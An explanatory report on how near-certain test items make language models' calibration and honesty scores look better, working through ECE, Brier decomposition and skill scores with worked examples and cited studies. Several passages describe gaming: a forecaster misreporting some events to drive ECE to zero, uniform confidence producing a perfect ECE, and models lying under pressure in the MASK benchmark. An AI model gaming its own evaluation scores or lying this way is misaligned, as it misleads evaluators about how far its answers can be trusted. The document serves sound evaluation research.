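# How easy items inflate calibration and honesty scores for language models

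## What calibration scores and honesty scores measure

Large language models write fluent answers whether or not the answers are right, so researchers test more than accuracy, the share of questions a model answers correctly. Calibration tests compare the confidence a model assigns to its answers with how often those answers are correct. Honesty tests compare a model's statements with its beliefs. Both kinds of test usually produce a single score, averaged over the whole test set, that depends heavily on how many of the questions were easy.

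Suppose a model is right on 93% of a test and its developer reports a calibration error of 4%, meaning that confidence and accuracy differ by four percentage points on average. That sounds like a model whose confidence people can rely on. But an average gap of four points is also what comes out when the gap is zero on nine questions in ten and forty points on the rest. If the rest are the hard questions, the model is badly wrong about its confidence exactly where a user needed a warning, and the 4% gives no hint of it. (The next section works this out on an invented test of 1,000 questions.)

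### Getting a confidence out of a model

Confidence here means the probability a model gives that its answer is correct. There is no agreed way to obtain it, but the simplest is to ask the model. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), which introduced the SimpleQA set of short factual questions, uses a prompt that asks for a best guess "along with your confidence as a percentage". In *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead showed each model its own full response and asked for a score from 0 (completely unsure) to 100 (absolutely certain).

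Another method uses the model's internal probabilities instead of a stated number. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) let a model answer a question, then showed it the question and the proposed answer and asked whether the answer was (A) True or (B) False. They took the probability the model assigned to "True", which they call P(True), as its confidence. P(True) worked much better when the prompt contained worked examples. Without them, the values were close to 50% and poorly calibrated. The method also requires access to token probabilities, which companies often do not offer for their commercial models.

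The remaining common method, often called self-consistency, is to ask a model the same question many times and count how often its answers agree. Yang and colleagues sampled ten answers per question and used the share that matched the first one as the model's confidence. If seven of the ten answers were the same, including the first, the confidence was 0.7.

These methods measure different things. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compares all three on one model, GPT-4.1 mini, with 50 questions from GPQA, a set of expert-level science questions. Self-consistency had a rank correlation of 0.31 with correctness, stated confidence 0.21 and P(True) 0.19. Fifty questions are too few to order the methods reliably, but none of the three correlations is strong. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), small instruction-tuned models, with 3 to 9 billion parameters,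 state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. The measures can also behave differently within one conversation. In the dialogues of *Not One Belief* (2026), P(True) ranked correct answers well but barely changed when the question came up again, while stated confidence drifted in one model as the conversation got longer, without any new evidence. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) reports that earlier comparisons found systematic overconfidence, large effects of the prompt's wording, and no method that was best in every setting.

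A calibration score also depends on when the model gives its confidence, at least for models that write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) point out in *CALIBER* that confidence given before the reasoning estimates whether the model will solve this kind of question, whereas confidence given afterwards estimates whether this particular answer is right. The score therefore reflects both the model and the method of asking, so two published scores are hard to compare if the methods differ.

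### The basic scores, on ten answers

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its success rate at every confidence level. For example, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. Suppose we score a model on ten questions. It gives five answers with 80% confidence, and four of them are correct. It gives the other five with 60% confidence, and only one is correct.

Most of the scores summarize what a **reliability diagram** shows. The diagram groups answers into bins by confidence and plots the share correct in each bin against the confidence. Points on the diagonal show perfect calibration, and points below it show overconfidence. Here the 80% answers lie on the diagonal and the 60% answers lie far below it, at 20% correct. The Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, a group of meteorologists, recommends in its guide also showing the number of forecasts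 in each bin. Without those counts, a reader cannot tell whether a point represents five answers or five thousand.

**Expected calibration error** (ECE) turns the diagram into one number, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, with each bin weighted by its size:

ECE = sum over bins of (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

In the example, the gaps are 0 and 0.4, and each bin holds half the answers, so ECE = 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20.

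The result depends on how the researcher draws the bins, as ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Confidence Bench*. They used ten bins of equal width, while Kadavath and colleagues used ten bins with equal numbers of predictions.

**Root-mean-square calibration error** squares the gaps, averages them, and then takes the square root, so one large gap counts for more than several small ones. In the example, it is √(0.5 × 0² + 0.5 × 0.4²) ≈ 0.28, compared with an ECE of 0.20.

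The **Brier score** is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. It needs no bins, and lower is better. At 80% confidence, the squared difference is 0.04 for a correct answer and 0.64 for a wrong one. At 60%, it is 0.16 for a correct answer and 0.36 for a wrong one. The squared differences for the ten answers add up to 2.4, so the Brier score is 0.24.

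**AUROC**, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, depends only on the order of the confidence values. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. The example has five correct and five wrong answers, which make 25 pairs. The correct answer has higher confidence in 16 pairs and ties in 8, so the AUROC is (16 + 4) ÷ 25 = 0.80.

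Chance level for AUROC is 0.5. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so it does not measure calibration. Halving every confidence in the example leaves it at 0.80.

### Why the Brier score is proper and ECE is not

A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probability it really holds. The Brier score has this property, and the proof is short. Say the true chance that an answer is correct is p, and the model reports q. The expected squared error is

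p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The model can influence only the first term, which is zero when q equals p, so exaggerating its confidence always raises the average penalty. If the true chance is 70%, the average penalty is 0.21 for reporting 70%, 0.25 for reporting 90% and 0.30 for reporting 100%.

Easy questions lower the score through the second term, which remains even when a model reports its chances perfectly. This term is 0.25 for a question the model gets right half the time and about 0.01 for one it gets right 99% of the time. A test full of near-certain questions therefore produces a low Brier score almost regardless of how good the model's confidence is on the others. Questions the model almost always gets wrong have the same effect. Kadavath and colleagues noticed that their smallest models had low Brier scores for P(True) on a programming test because nearly everything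 those models wrote was wrong, so they could score well by rating every answer as probably wrong. Meteorologists deal with the problem by splitting the Brier score into parts and comparing it with the score of a simple reference forecast.

ECE fails the test of propriety in an almost embarrassing way. Take the ten answers again and replace every confidence with 50%, the model's overall accuracy:

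| Score | Original confidences | 50% for every answer |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.20 | 0 |
| Root-mean-square error | 0.28 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| AUROC | 0.80 | 0.50 |

The model now has a perfect ECE, but its confidence no longer indicates which answers to doubt. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on uncertainty in classifiers, describes the same manoeuvre and calls it "absurd". The Brier score gets slightly worse and AUROC drops to chance, which is one reason to report both alongside ECE.

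Even when no model is gaming the score, ECE can rank an honest model below an uninformative one. Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025), in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, consider events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between one third and two thirds. A forecaster who always says 50% has an ECE that shrinks towards zero as the sample grows. A forecaster who reports each true probability has an ECE of at least one third, because every reported value is different and each is compared with a single outcome of 0 or 1. Wider bins reduce this problem but don't eliminate it. Hartline and colleagues proved that, for the calibration measures then known, replacing all of a forecaster's reports with their average never makes the error larger.

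*Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (Gokul, Hartline and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a forecaster uses events with certain outcomes to hide calibration error. The forecaster predicts 100 fair coin flips, then 100 events that certainly do not happen, then 100 that certainly do. An honest forecaster says 50%, then 0%, then 100%. If the coin lands heads 54 times, this forecaster has an ECE of about 0.013 from bad luck. A strategic forecaster improves the score by misreporting eight of the events it knows will not happen, saying 50% instead of 0%. The 50% group then contains 54 successes in 108, and the ECE is exactly zero.

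Researchers have found partial remedies. Hartline and colleagues constructed a calibration measure whose expected value is lowest when forecasters report honestly, provided all forecasts are made before the outcomes are known. Gokul and colleagues proved that when forecasts are made one after another, no measure can both have this property and reliably distinguish calibrated forecasters from miscalibrated ones, though they could get extremely close. The Brier score can't fully replace a calibration measure, because a perfectly calibrated model can still have a high Brier score if its questions are hard.

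### Accuracy, truthfulness and honesty

People often mix up the terms used for honesty scores. Kadavath and colleagues use "honesty" broadly, to include truthfulness and calibration. This report follows the narrower usage in *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), which tests whether models lie under pressure. One of the facts in the benchmark is that the US poverty rate in 2020 was 11.4%.

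- *Accuracy* is about getting the fact right. A model that answers "11.4%" to a neutral question is accurate on this item.
- *Truthfulness* is about whether a statement is true. A model that writes "4%" in a press release has written something untruthful, whatever it believes.
- *Honesty* is about whether a statement matches the model's belief. A model that answers "11.4%" when asked neutrally and then writes "4%" in the press release is dishonest. A model that believes the figure is 9% and writes "9%" is honest and wrong.

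It is even possible to be truthful and dishonest at once, if a model believes 9% and writes "11.4%" in order to mislead.

People disagree about whether language models have beliefs, so Ren and colleagues use a working definition, under which a belief is the answer a model gives consistently when nothing pushes it to lie. They ask for the fact three times in neutral terms, add two indirect questions for yes-or-no facts, and record "no belief" if the answers conflict. Then they put the model in a situation that rewards a false statement and compare what it says with its earlier answers. Their definition of lying also requires the intent to make someone believe the statement. They build that intent into the scenarios and do not check for it separately, which is a weakness, though a hard one to avoid.

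Many tests that developers present as honesty tests contain only neutral questions. Ren and colleagues argue that these tests mostly measure accuracy, so a model that knows more looks more honest.

### What makes an item easy

An item is one question, scenario or task in a test set. It is easy, or near-certain, for a given model if that model gets it right with probability close to 1. A smaller model may fail about half the time on arithmetic that a larger one never gets wrong, so a test set is easy or hard only relative to a particular model.

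Kadavath and colleagues measured how easy a question is for a model by sampling 30 answers and computing the share that were correct. A question with 20 correct answers out of 30 scores 0.67 for that model, and an easy item is one that scores close to 1. A model can score well on a question without knowing the answer, because some questions are easy to get right by luck. For example, a model asked for any composite number between 1 and 100 will be right about three times in four if it picks numbers at random, an example the paper credits to Owain Evans. The score also differs from self-consistency, because a model that gives the same wrong answer every time is consistent but scores 0.

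An item on an honesty test is easy when the model has no reason to lie, even if the question is obscure and hard to answer correctly. A model may know the poverty rate and still misstate it when an instruction or a role gives it a reason to, so an item that is easy on an accuracy test may be hard on an honesty test. Models are nearly certain to pass scenarios where a false statement gains nothing, and passing any number of them doesn't show how a model behaves when it could gain something by lying.

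Tornado forecasters met the problem of easy items long before anyone tested language models, because most days have no tornado. In 1884 J. P. Finley of the US Army Signal Corps published the results of 2,803 tornado forecasts for districts of the central and eastern United States. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) puts the share of correct forecasts at 96.6%. Two months after Finley's paper, the geologist G. K. Gilbert pointed out that forecasting "no tornado" every time would have scored 98.2%. Gilbert called it a "serious fallacy" to treat forecasts of a tornado and forecasts of no tornado as equally difficult. Finley had predicted 28 of the 51 tornado cases, which may well have been a real achievement for 1884, but 2,680 of his 2,708 correct forecasts were for no tornado.

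## How near-certain items lower the measured calibration error

Including many easy questions lowers a model's ECE, just as days without tornadoes raised Finley's share of correct forecasts. The simplest way this happens is dilution, as a hypothetical test of 1,000 questions illustrates.

### Dilution in a test of 1,000 questions

Suppose a model answers 900 easy questions and 100 hard ones. On the easy questions it gives 99% confidence and gets 99% right. On the hard ones it gives 80% confidence and gets 40% right.

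| Group | Questions | Confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Share of test × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 900 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0 | 0 |
| Hard | 100 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.04 |
| All | 1,000 | 0.971 | 0.931 | | ECE = 0.04 |

On the hard questions alone, ECE is 0.40, ten times the figure for the whole test. At 80% confidence, the model's answers are wrong more often than right. Even the root-mean-square calibration error for the whole test is only √(0.1 × 0.4²) ≈ 0.13.

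The easy questions contribute nothing to the sum, so ECE depends only on how many of them there are:

ECE = 0.4 × (1 − share of easy questions)

| Share of easy questions | ECE | Root-mean-square error |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 50% | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| 90% | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| 95% | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| 99% | 0.004 | 0.04 |

Adding another 1,000 easy questions to this test raises their share from 90% to 95% and halves the ECE, with no change to the model. Comparing two published scores can mislead for the same reason. If a second model is overconfident by 20 points on hard questions and its test is half easy questions, its ECE is 0.10. That looks worse than the first model's 0.04, even though the second model is half as overconfident on hard questions.

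Maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any bin, is harder to dilute with easy questions. In the example, it stays at 0.40 however many the developer adds. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports this measure for models that had to fill in missing parts of proofs. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had an error of 0.008 at its highest confidence level but 0.5 in its worst bin. For Claude Opus 4.5, the two figures were 0.05 and 0.22. However, the worst bin may hold only a handful of answers, in which case the maximum is mostly due to chance.

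### Familiar and unfamiliar questions

Real models show the same contrast when researchers report ECE separately for easy and hard material. In *Know When You're Wrong* (2026), the open model Qwen3 30B answers 96.4% of the grade-school mathematics problems in GSM8K correctly and has an ECE of 0.026. On the trivia questions in TriviaQA, it answers 73.0% correctly and has an ECE of 0.181. If the model was overconfident in every bin, its ECE equals its average confidence minus its accuracy. Its average confidence would then be about 0.99 on the mathematics and 0.91 on the trivia, a drop of 8 points, while its accuracy fell by 23. Its AUROC was higher on the trivia (0.86) than on the mathematics (0.79), even though its ECE was far worse on the trivia.

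Mathematics and trivia differ in more than difficulty, so Jiang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) made a closer comparison in *Evaluating Large Language Model with Knowledge Oriented Language Specific Simple Question Answering*. They wrote short factual questions from Wikipedia articles in nine languages, including Thai, Hungarian and Arabic. The general set of 1,306 questions came from the articles with the most links to other language editions, on the assumption that such facts are known worldwide. The specific set of 841 came from articles that exist in only one language. They asked 12 models to answer the questions and give a confidence from 0 to 100.

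The average ECE was 0.13 on the general questions and 0.50 on the specific ones. Both sets cover the same nine languages, so language doesn't explain the difference. Translating the questions into English lowered the average ECE to 0.06 on the general questions but only to 0.48 on the specific ones.

Four of the models show how much an easy set can conceal:

| Model | Accuracy, general | ECE, general | Accuracy, specific | ECE, specific |
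|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 89.9% | 0.05 | 34.2% | 0.43 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 91.1% | 0.06 | 30.5% | 0.33 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 87.0% | 0.06 | 29.2% | 0.51 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 83.5% | 0.07 | 23.1% | 0.57 |

These models have nearly the same ECE on general facts, but on specific facts their ECEs range from 0.33 to 0.57. The two DeepSeek models show this most clearly. They have the same ECE on the general questions and nearly the same accuracy on the specific ones, yet their ECEs there differ by 0.18. A test limited to well-known facts would have missed that difference.

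Newer models are also poorly calibrated on unfamiliar questions. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MSQA*, had native speakers write 1,064 questions about local history, customs and expressions in 11 language groups. ECE was 0.34 for GPT-5.2, 0.39 for Gemini 3.1 Pro (the most accurate model in the benchmark) and 0.68 for Qwen3-Next. When they stated more than 90% confidence, most of the models were right only 20% to 50% of the time. Chen and colleagues give no ECE for familiar questions, so their results don't show how much worse calibration is on unfamiliar ones.

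### Errors that cancel inside a bin

In the 1,000-question example the easy and hard answers fall into different bins, so the 40-point gap at least enters the average in full. When they share a bin, the gap can disappear altogether. *Beyond ECE* (2026) rewrites the formula in a way that makes this plain:

ECE = (1 ÷ number of answers) × sum over bins of |sum over the bin's answers of (outcome − confidence)|

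The absolute value comes after the inner sum. Within a bin, an answer with too little confidence therefore offsets an answer with too much.

Suppose a model gives 85% confidence to 100 answers. Fifty of them are easy and all correct. The other fifty are harder, and 35 of them (70%) are correct. Overall, 85 of the 100 answers are correct, so the gap between confidence and accuracy is zero. Scored separately, each group has an ECE of 0.15. Narrower bins can't separate the two groups, because every answer has the same confidence. The model is perfectly calibrated by the usual definition, but it is overconfident for a user who asks only the harder kind of question.

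Slight underconfidence on many easy questions can cancel out large overconfidence on a few hard ones. A model might give 93% confidence on 900 easy questions and get 99% of them right, then give 95% confidence on 100 hard questions and get 41% right. Its confidence is 6 points too low on the first group and 54 points too high on the second. If both groups fall in a bin that runs from 90% to 100%, the errors cancel exactly, since 900 × 0.06 = 100 × 0.54, and ECE is zero.

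Narrower bins would expose that second case, but the bins commonly used often put nearly all answers into one. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, asked five small Qwen2.5 models for a confidence from 0 to 100. Of the 15,000 responses, 13,121 (about 87%) were 90 or higher and would share the top bin if ten bins of equal width were used. Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, found in simulations based on image classifiers that bins with equal numbers of answers consistently gave more accurate estimates than bins of equal width. They also cite a proof that, with unlimited data, binning can only make the calibration error look smaller than it is.

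As long as the bins stay the same, the ECE of a whole test can't exceed the weighted average of its groups' ECEs, because cancellation between groups can only lower it. For GPT-4o on the two sets by Jiang and colleagues, the ECE of all 2,147 questions together is therefore at most 0.20. If 95% of the questions had been general ones, it would have been at most about 0.07.

### One confidence for every answer

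A model can also get a low ECE without separating easy from hard questions at all. The ten answers in the previous section had an ECE of zero once every confidence was 50%, the model's accuracy. Yang and colleagues give the general formulas. Let a be the model's accuracy and q the single confidence it attaches to every answer. All answers fall into one bin, so

ECE = |a − q|

For the Brier score, a share a of the answers is correct and has a squared error of (1 − q)², while the remaining 1 − a has a squared error of q²:

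Brier = a(1 − q)² + (1 − a)q² = q² + a(1 − 2q)

If the model is overconfident, so that its confidence q is above its accuracy a, ECE is q − a and shrinks as accuracy rises. A model that gives 95% confidence on every answer has an ECE of 0.25 on a test where it gets 70% right and 0.05 on a test where it gets 90% right. Its Brier score also falls, from about 0.27 to 0.09, because the coefficient on accuracy, 1 − 2q, is negative for any confidence above one half. The model behaved identically on both tests, so both scores improved only because the second test had easier questions.

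ECE is zero when q = a. In the 1,000-question example, replacing both confidence levels with 93.1%, the overall accuracy, lowers ECE from 0.04 to 0. But the model's confidence on the hard questions rises from 80% to 93.1%, so its overconfidence there grows from 40 points to 53. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) warns that uniformly high confidence can produce a deceptively low ECE where accuracy is high.

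Chidambaram and Ge (2024), in *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, compared the trick of giving every prediction the same confidence with several standard corrections. They measured a popular image classifier's accuracy on 10,000 images and used that number as its confidence on each of 40,000 others. The standard corrections included temperature scaling, which adjusts all of a model's confidences with one fitted parameter.

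| Method | Accuracy | ECE | Negative log-likelihood | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 85.1% | 0.094 | 0.65 | 0.227 |
| Temperature scaling | 85.1% | 0.026 | 0.57 | 0.220 |
| Same confidence for every image | 85.1% | 0.002 | 1.45 | 0.275 |

The useless method easily wins on ECE and accuracy. The last two columns are proper scores, and it does badly on both. Negative log-likelihood, for example, penalizes a model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the right answer. Part of the 
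poor performance arises because Chidambaram and Ge had to choose how to distribute the leftover probability. They spread it evenly over the classifier's other categories, which discards whatever the classifier knew about the runner-up. Still, the result was awkward for the field in 2024. They list several influential papers, including early studies of language models, that reported only accuracy and variants of ECE, or reported only those in the main text. They don't dispute those papers' findings, many of which later work confirmed, but they object that accuracy and ECE could not have ruled out a trivial method.

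Measured calibration error can be low without anyone trying to lower it. Ghosh and colleagues compared the Qwen2.5 models' stated confidence with the agreement among ten sampled answers, on 842 questions of which the models got 28% right. Stated confidence had the better ECE, 0.037 against 0.070, but the worse Brier score, 0.171 against 0.147, and was only about half as good at separating correct answers from wrong ones. This happened because stated confidence, after calibration, stayed close to the models' overall accuracy. In nine of the ten combinations of model and question set, it never went above 50%. These questions were mostly hard for the models, so confidence close to overall accuracy gives a low ECE at any level of difficulty. Easy tests make it more likely that a model that always states high confidence will match its overall accuracy by accident.

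### Sampling noise is smaller near certainty

Even a perfectly calibrated model has an ECE above zero on a finite test. If its true accuracy in a bin is 50%, a sample of 100 answers will usually contain a few more or a few fewer than 50 correct ones. ECE uses the absolute value of the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin, so these random deviations add up across bins instead of canceling.

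The size of the effect depends on how easy the questions are. For n answers with true accuracy p, the observed accuracy has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). The average absolute deviation of a normal distribution is √(2/π) times its standard deviation, so the expected gap from chance alone is about

√(2p(1 − p) ÷ (πn))

Even a perfectly calibrated model will usually show some expected calibration error (ECE), because its accuracy on a finite sample varies by chance. With 100 answers in a bin, the average gap between confidence and accuracy due to chance is about 0.04 at a confidence of 0.5 and about 0.008 at 0.99. A perfectly calibrated model will therefore tend to get a lower ECE on near-certain questions, even though its calibration is no better there.

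Suppose a perfectly calibrated model answers 1,000 questions that are all close to coin flips for it, and is scored in ten bins of 100. Chance alone gives it an expected ECE of about 0.04. The model in the main example also has an ECE of 0.04, even though it is overconfident by 40 points on every hard question. If that model were perfectly calibrated on both the easy and the hard questions, its expected ECE from chance would be only about 0.006.

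Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) encountered this bias in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* when they compared image classifiers of different accuracy. After temperature scaling, ECE had an almost linear relationship with the classifiers' error rate, but the number of bins determined whether the line sloped up or down. Using more bins leaves fewer answers in each, which adds noise, and this affects the less accurate classifiers more. Researchers using different bins for the same classifiers could have reached opposite conclusions about whether more accurate models are better calibrated.

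Scoring the hard questions separately would help, but there are often few of them, which makes the result noisy. In one simulation, Roelofs and colleagues needed more than 10,000 answers to detect a calibration error of 2% reliably, and with fewer than 500 answers they could detect only errors above 10%. On 100 questions, a gap of 40 points between confidence and accuracy is unlikely to be noise, because it is about eight times the standard deviation of the observed accuracy. A gap of 5 points is only about one standard deviation, so it could easily be noise.

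A researcher can use simulation to check whether chance alone could explain a measured ECE. The method in *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) keeps the model's confidences, randomly marks each answer correct with probability equal to its confidence, and computes ECE. After 300 repetitions, the 95th percentile shows how high the ECE of a perfectly calibrated model could plausibly be. In that paper's data, two of the four groups of questions had an ECE within the range expected by chance. The simulation takes little compute and accounts for the lower noise on near-certain items.

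### When easy items raise the error

Except for the points about noise and constant confidence, everything above assumes that the model's confidence is about right on easy questions, or that its errors there offset errors elsewhere. If the easy and hard answers fall into separate bins, adding easy questions lowers ECE only when the gap between confidence and accuracy is smaller on them than on the rest. Suppose a model is overconfident by 5 points on 100 hard questions, and on 900 easy ones its confidence is 90% but its accuracy is 99%. The hard questions alone give an ECE of 0.05. The full test gives 0.9 × 0.09 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.086, nearly all of it from the easy questions. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of eleven models, builds on research that found this pattern in people, who were underconfident on easy tasks and overconfident on hard ones.

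## Splitting the Brier score and comparing it with a base-rate forecast

Meteorologists split the Brier score into parts that measure calibration separately from the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. They also compare the score with that of a forecast that always gives the event's base rate. This comparison is the standard correction for easy items, and it changes the conclusions about several language models. However, it is unreliable when the base rate is close to 0 or 1, and it still depends on the mix of items.

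### The three parts of the Brier score

The meteorologist Allan Murphy published this split of the Brier score in 1973. Vieira (2026) gives a short derivation in *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition*. The derivation starts by sorting the answers into groups with the same confidence. For each group, let w be its share of all answers, q its confidence and c the fraction of its answers that are correct. Let a be the accuracy on the whole test.

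Inside one group, the average squared error is

(q − c)² + c(1 − c)

This is the identity behind the proof that the Brier score is proper, with the group's accuracy in place of the true chance. Averaging over all groups gives

Brier = sum of w(q − c)² + sum of w·c(1 − c)

The first sum is the reliability term, which measures calibration error. The name is confusing, because a high value means poor calibration. F. Sanders had already separated this term from the rest of the score in 1963.

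The second sum is the error that would remain if the model's confidence were perfectly calibrated. It still mixes the difficulty of the test with the model's success at sorting its answers. The law of total variance separates the two, because the variance of all outcomes equals the average variance inside the groups plus the variance between them:

a(1 − a) = sum of w·c(1 − c) + sum of w(c − a)²

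Solving for the first sum on the right and substituting it into the previous equation gives Murphy's result:

Brier = sum of w(q − c)² − sum of w(c − a)² + a(1 − a)

Brier = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Resolution is high if accuracy differs a lot between confidence levels. It depends on how the answers are grouped by confidence, not on the confidence values themselves. If the confidence for one group changed from 80% to 30% and the group kept the same answers, resolution would stay the same but the reliability term would change. Uncertainty depends only on overall accuracy.

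In the test of 1,000 questions from the previous section, the two groups contribute as follows:

| Group | Share | Confidence | Accuracy | Reliability | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0 | 0.9 × (0.99 − 0.931)² = 0.0031 |
| Hard | 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.1 × (0.80 − 0.40)² = 0.0160 | 0.1 × (0.40 − 0.931)² = 0.0282 |
| All | 1 | 0.971 | 0.931 | 0.0160 | 0.0313 |

Uncertainty is 0.931 × 0.069 = 0.0642, so the Brier score is 0.0160 − 0.0313 + 0.0642 = 0.0489. Giving the hard questions lower confidence than the easy ones lowers the Brier score by 0.0313, but the model loses about half of that gain because the lower confidence, 80%, is still far too high. With 40% confidence on the hard questions, its Brier score would have been 0.0329. If its confidence had been 93.1% on every question, reliability and resolution would both have been zero and the Brier score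 would have risen to 0.0642, even though ECE would have been zero.

The equation is exact only if every answer in a group has the same confidence. Researchers usually group answers into bins, such as 90% to 100% confidence, so the parts do not quite add up to the Brier score. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (Xi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports these parts for two open reasoning models, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-8B, on four sets of factual questions. It compares the confidence a model states with the output of a probe, a simple classifier that uses the model's internal activations to estimate whether its answer is right. With ten bins, the sum of the parts matched the probe's Brier score to within 0.001.

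For stated confidence, Xi and colleagues put the discrepancy at 0.003 to 0.006, but some of their printed figures differ by more. For Qwen3-14B on the NQ-open questions, the parts sum to 0.433 and the Brier score is 0.416. This difference of 0.017 is large compared with the resolution they report there, which is only 0.023.

### Perfect calibration without information

A forecaster can have a perfect reliability term and no resolution. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a papal conclave of 100 cardinals. One forecaster gives every cardinal a 1% chance of becoming pope. One of the hundred wins, so this forecaster is perfectly calibrated, but the forecast doesn't distinguish between the cardinals. A better-informed forecaster gives 10% to each of five favorites and about 0.5% to each of the other 95, and one of the favorites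 wins. This forecaster's calibration is worse, because 20% of the favorites won rather than the predicted 10%.

| Forecaster | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% for every cardinal | 0 | 0 | 0.0099 | 0.0099 |
| Five favorites at 10% | 0.0005 | 0.0019 | 0.0099 | 0.0085 |

The informed forecaster has the better Brier score because the gain in resolution is more than three times the loss in reliability. But a single conclave is a very small test, and the result is partly luck. If the cardinals had elected one of the 95 outsiders, the informed forecaster would have scored 0.0104, slightly worse than the forecaster who gave everyone a 1% chance.

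### Skill and the tornado forecasts

A Brier score of 0.0085 sounds excellent, but the forecaster who knew nothing about the cardinals scored 0.0099. The Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research gives the example of forecasting clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season, which is accurate and has little value. Meteorologists therefore measure skill, the improvement over a simple reference forecast as a share of the largest possible improvement:

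skill = (score − reference score) ÷ (perfect score − reference score)

A perfect forecaster has a skill of 1, and a forecaster that scores the same as the reference has a skill of 0. Skill is negative when the reference scores better, and it has no lower limit.

Finley's tornado forecasts were right in 2,708 of 2,803 cases, but always forecasting "no tornado" would have been right in 2,752. His skill against that reference is therefore (2,708 − 2,752) ÷ (2,803 − 2,752) = −0.86, and a negative score means he did worse than the reference.

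Finley's forecasts were better than this suggests. A tornado occurred in 28 of the 100 cases where he forecast one, and in 23 of the 2,703 cases where he did not. Tornadoes were therefore about 33 times as likely after a warning as without one, so the forecasts had resolution. They were poorly calibrated, because a plain "yes" amounts to 100% confidence and tornadoes followed only 28% of the time. If Finley had said "28%" and "0.9%" instead of "yes" and "no", his Brier score would have been better than the base-rate forecast's, with a skill of 0.14.

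For probabilities, the usual reference is a forecaster who gives the base rate every time. When a model states confidence in its own answers, the base rate is its accuracy, a. The reference forecaster has no calibration error and no resolution, so its Brier score equals the uncertainty, a(1 − a). A perfect Brier score is 0, which gives the Brier skill score:

Brier skill score = 1 − Brier ÷ a(1 − a) = (resolution − reliability) ÷ uncertainty

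In the example, this is (0.0313 − 0.0160) ÷ 0.0642 = 0.24. The model's squared error is 24% lower than it would be if the model gave 93.1%, its overall accuracy, as its confidence on every question.

Correcting for the base rate can reverse a comparison. For Qwen3-14B, the probe built by Xi and colleagues had a Brier score of 0.081 on TriviaQA and 0.076 on SimpleQA, so it looks slightly better on SimpleQA. But the model got 73% of the TriviaQA questions right and only 7% of the SimpleQA questions, so the uncertainty is 0.197 on TriviaQA and 0.061 on SimpleQA. The skill, which is one minus the Brier score divided by the uncertainty, is 0.59 on TriviaQA and −0.25 on SimpleQA. On SimpleQA, giving every answer the same 7% confidence would have scored better than the probe.

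### Confidence in lines of code

Skill scores suit generated code well because most lines in a generated program need no correction. In *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models*, Gros and Devanbu (2025) had GPT-4o and a smaller model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, write solutions to 1,775 programming problems. When a solution failed its tests, two stronger models looked for the smallest change that would make it pass. Lines that the repair left unchanged counted as correct. Gros and Devanbu then compared several ways of estimating the probability that a line would be left unchanged.

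They also tried Platt scaling on each method. This fits a two-parameter curve that converts raw confidence into a probability closer to the observed accuracy. For GPT-4o's lines, the results were:

| Method | ECE before scaling | Skill before scaling | ECE after scaling | Skill after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.29 | −0.34 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Agreement among several samples | 0.20 | −0.13 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
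| Confidence stated for each line | 0.26 | −0.18 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| Probe using a 7-billion-parameter model | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.22 |

After scaling, token probability has the best ECE in the table and the worst skill. Platt scaling moved nearly all its values close to the base rate, which Gros and Devanbu call "bucket collapse", so a programmer could not use them to decide which lines to check. Stated confidence has by far the worst ECE after scaling, but its skill, 0.17, is more than five times as high. That is a respectable result, since Gros and Devanbu say forecasters in other fields conventionally consider 0.05 desirable.

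### Deciding which answers a person must check

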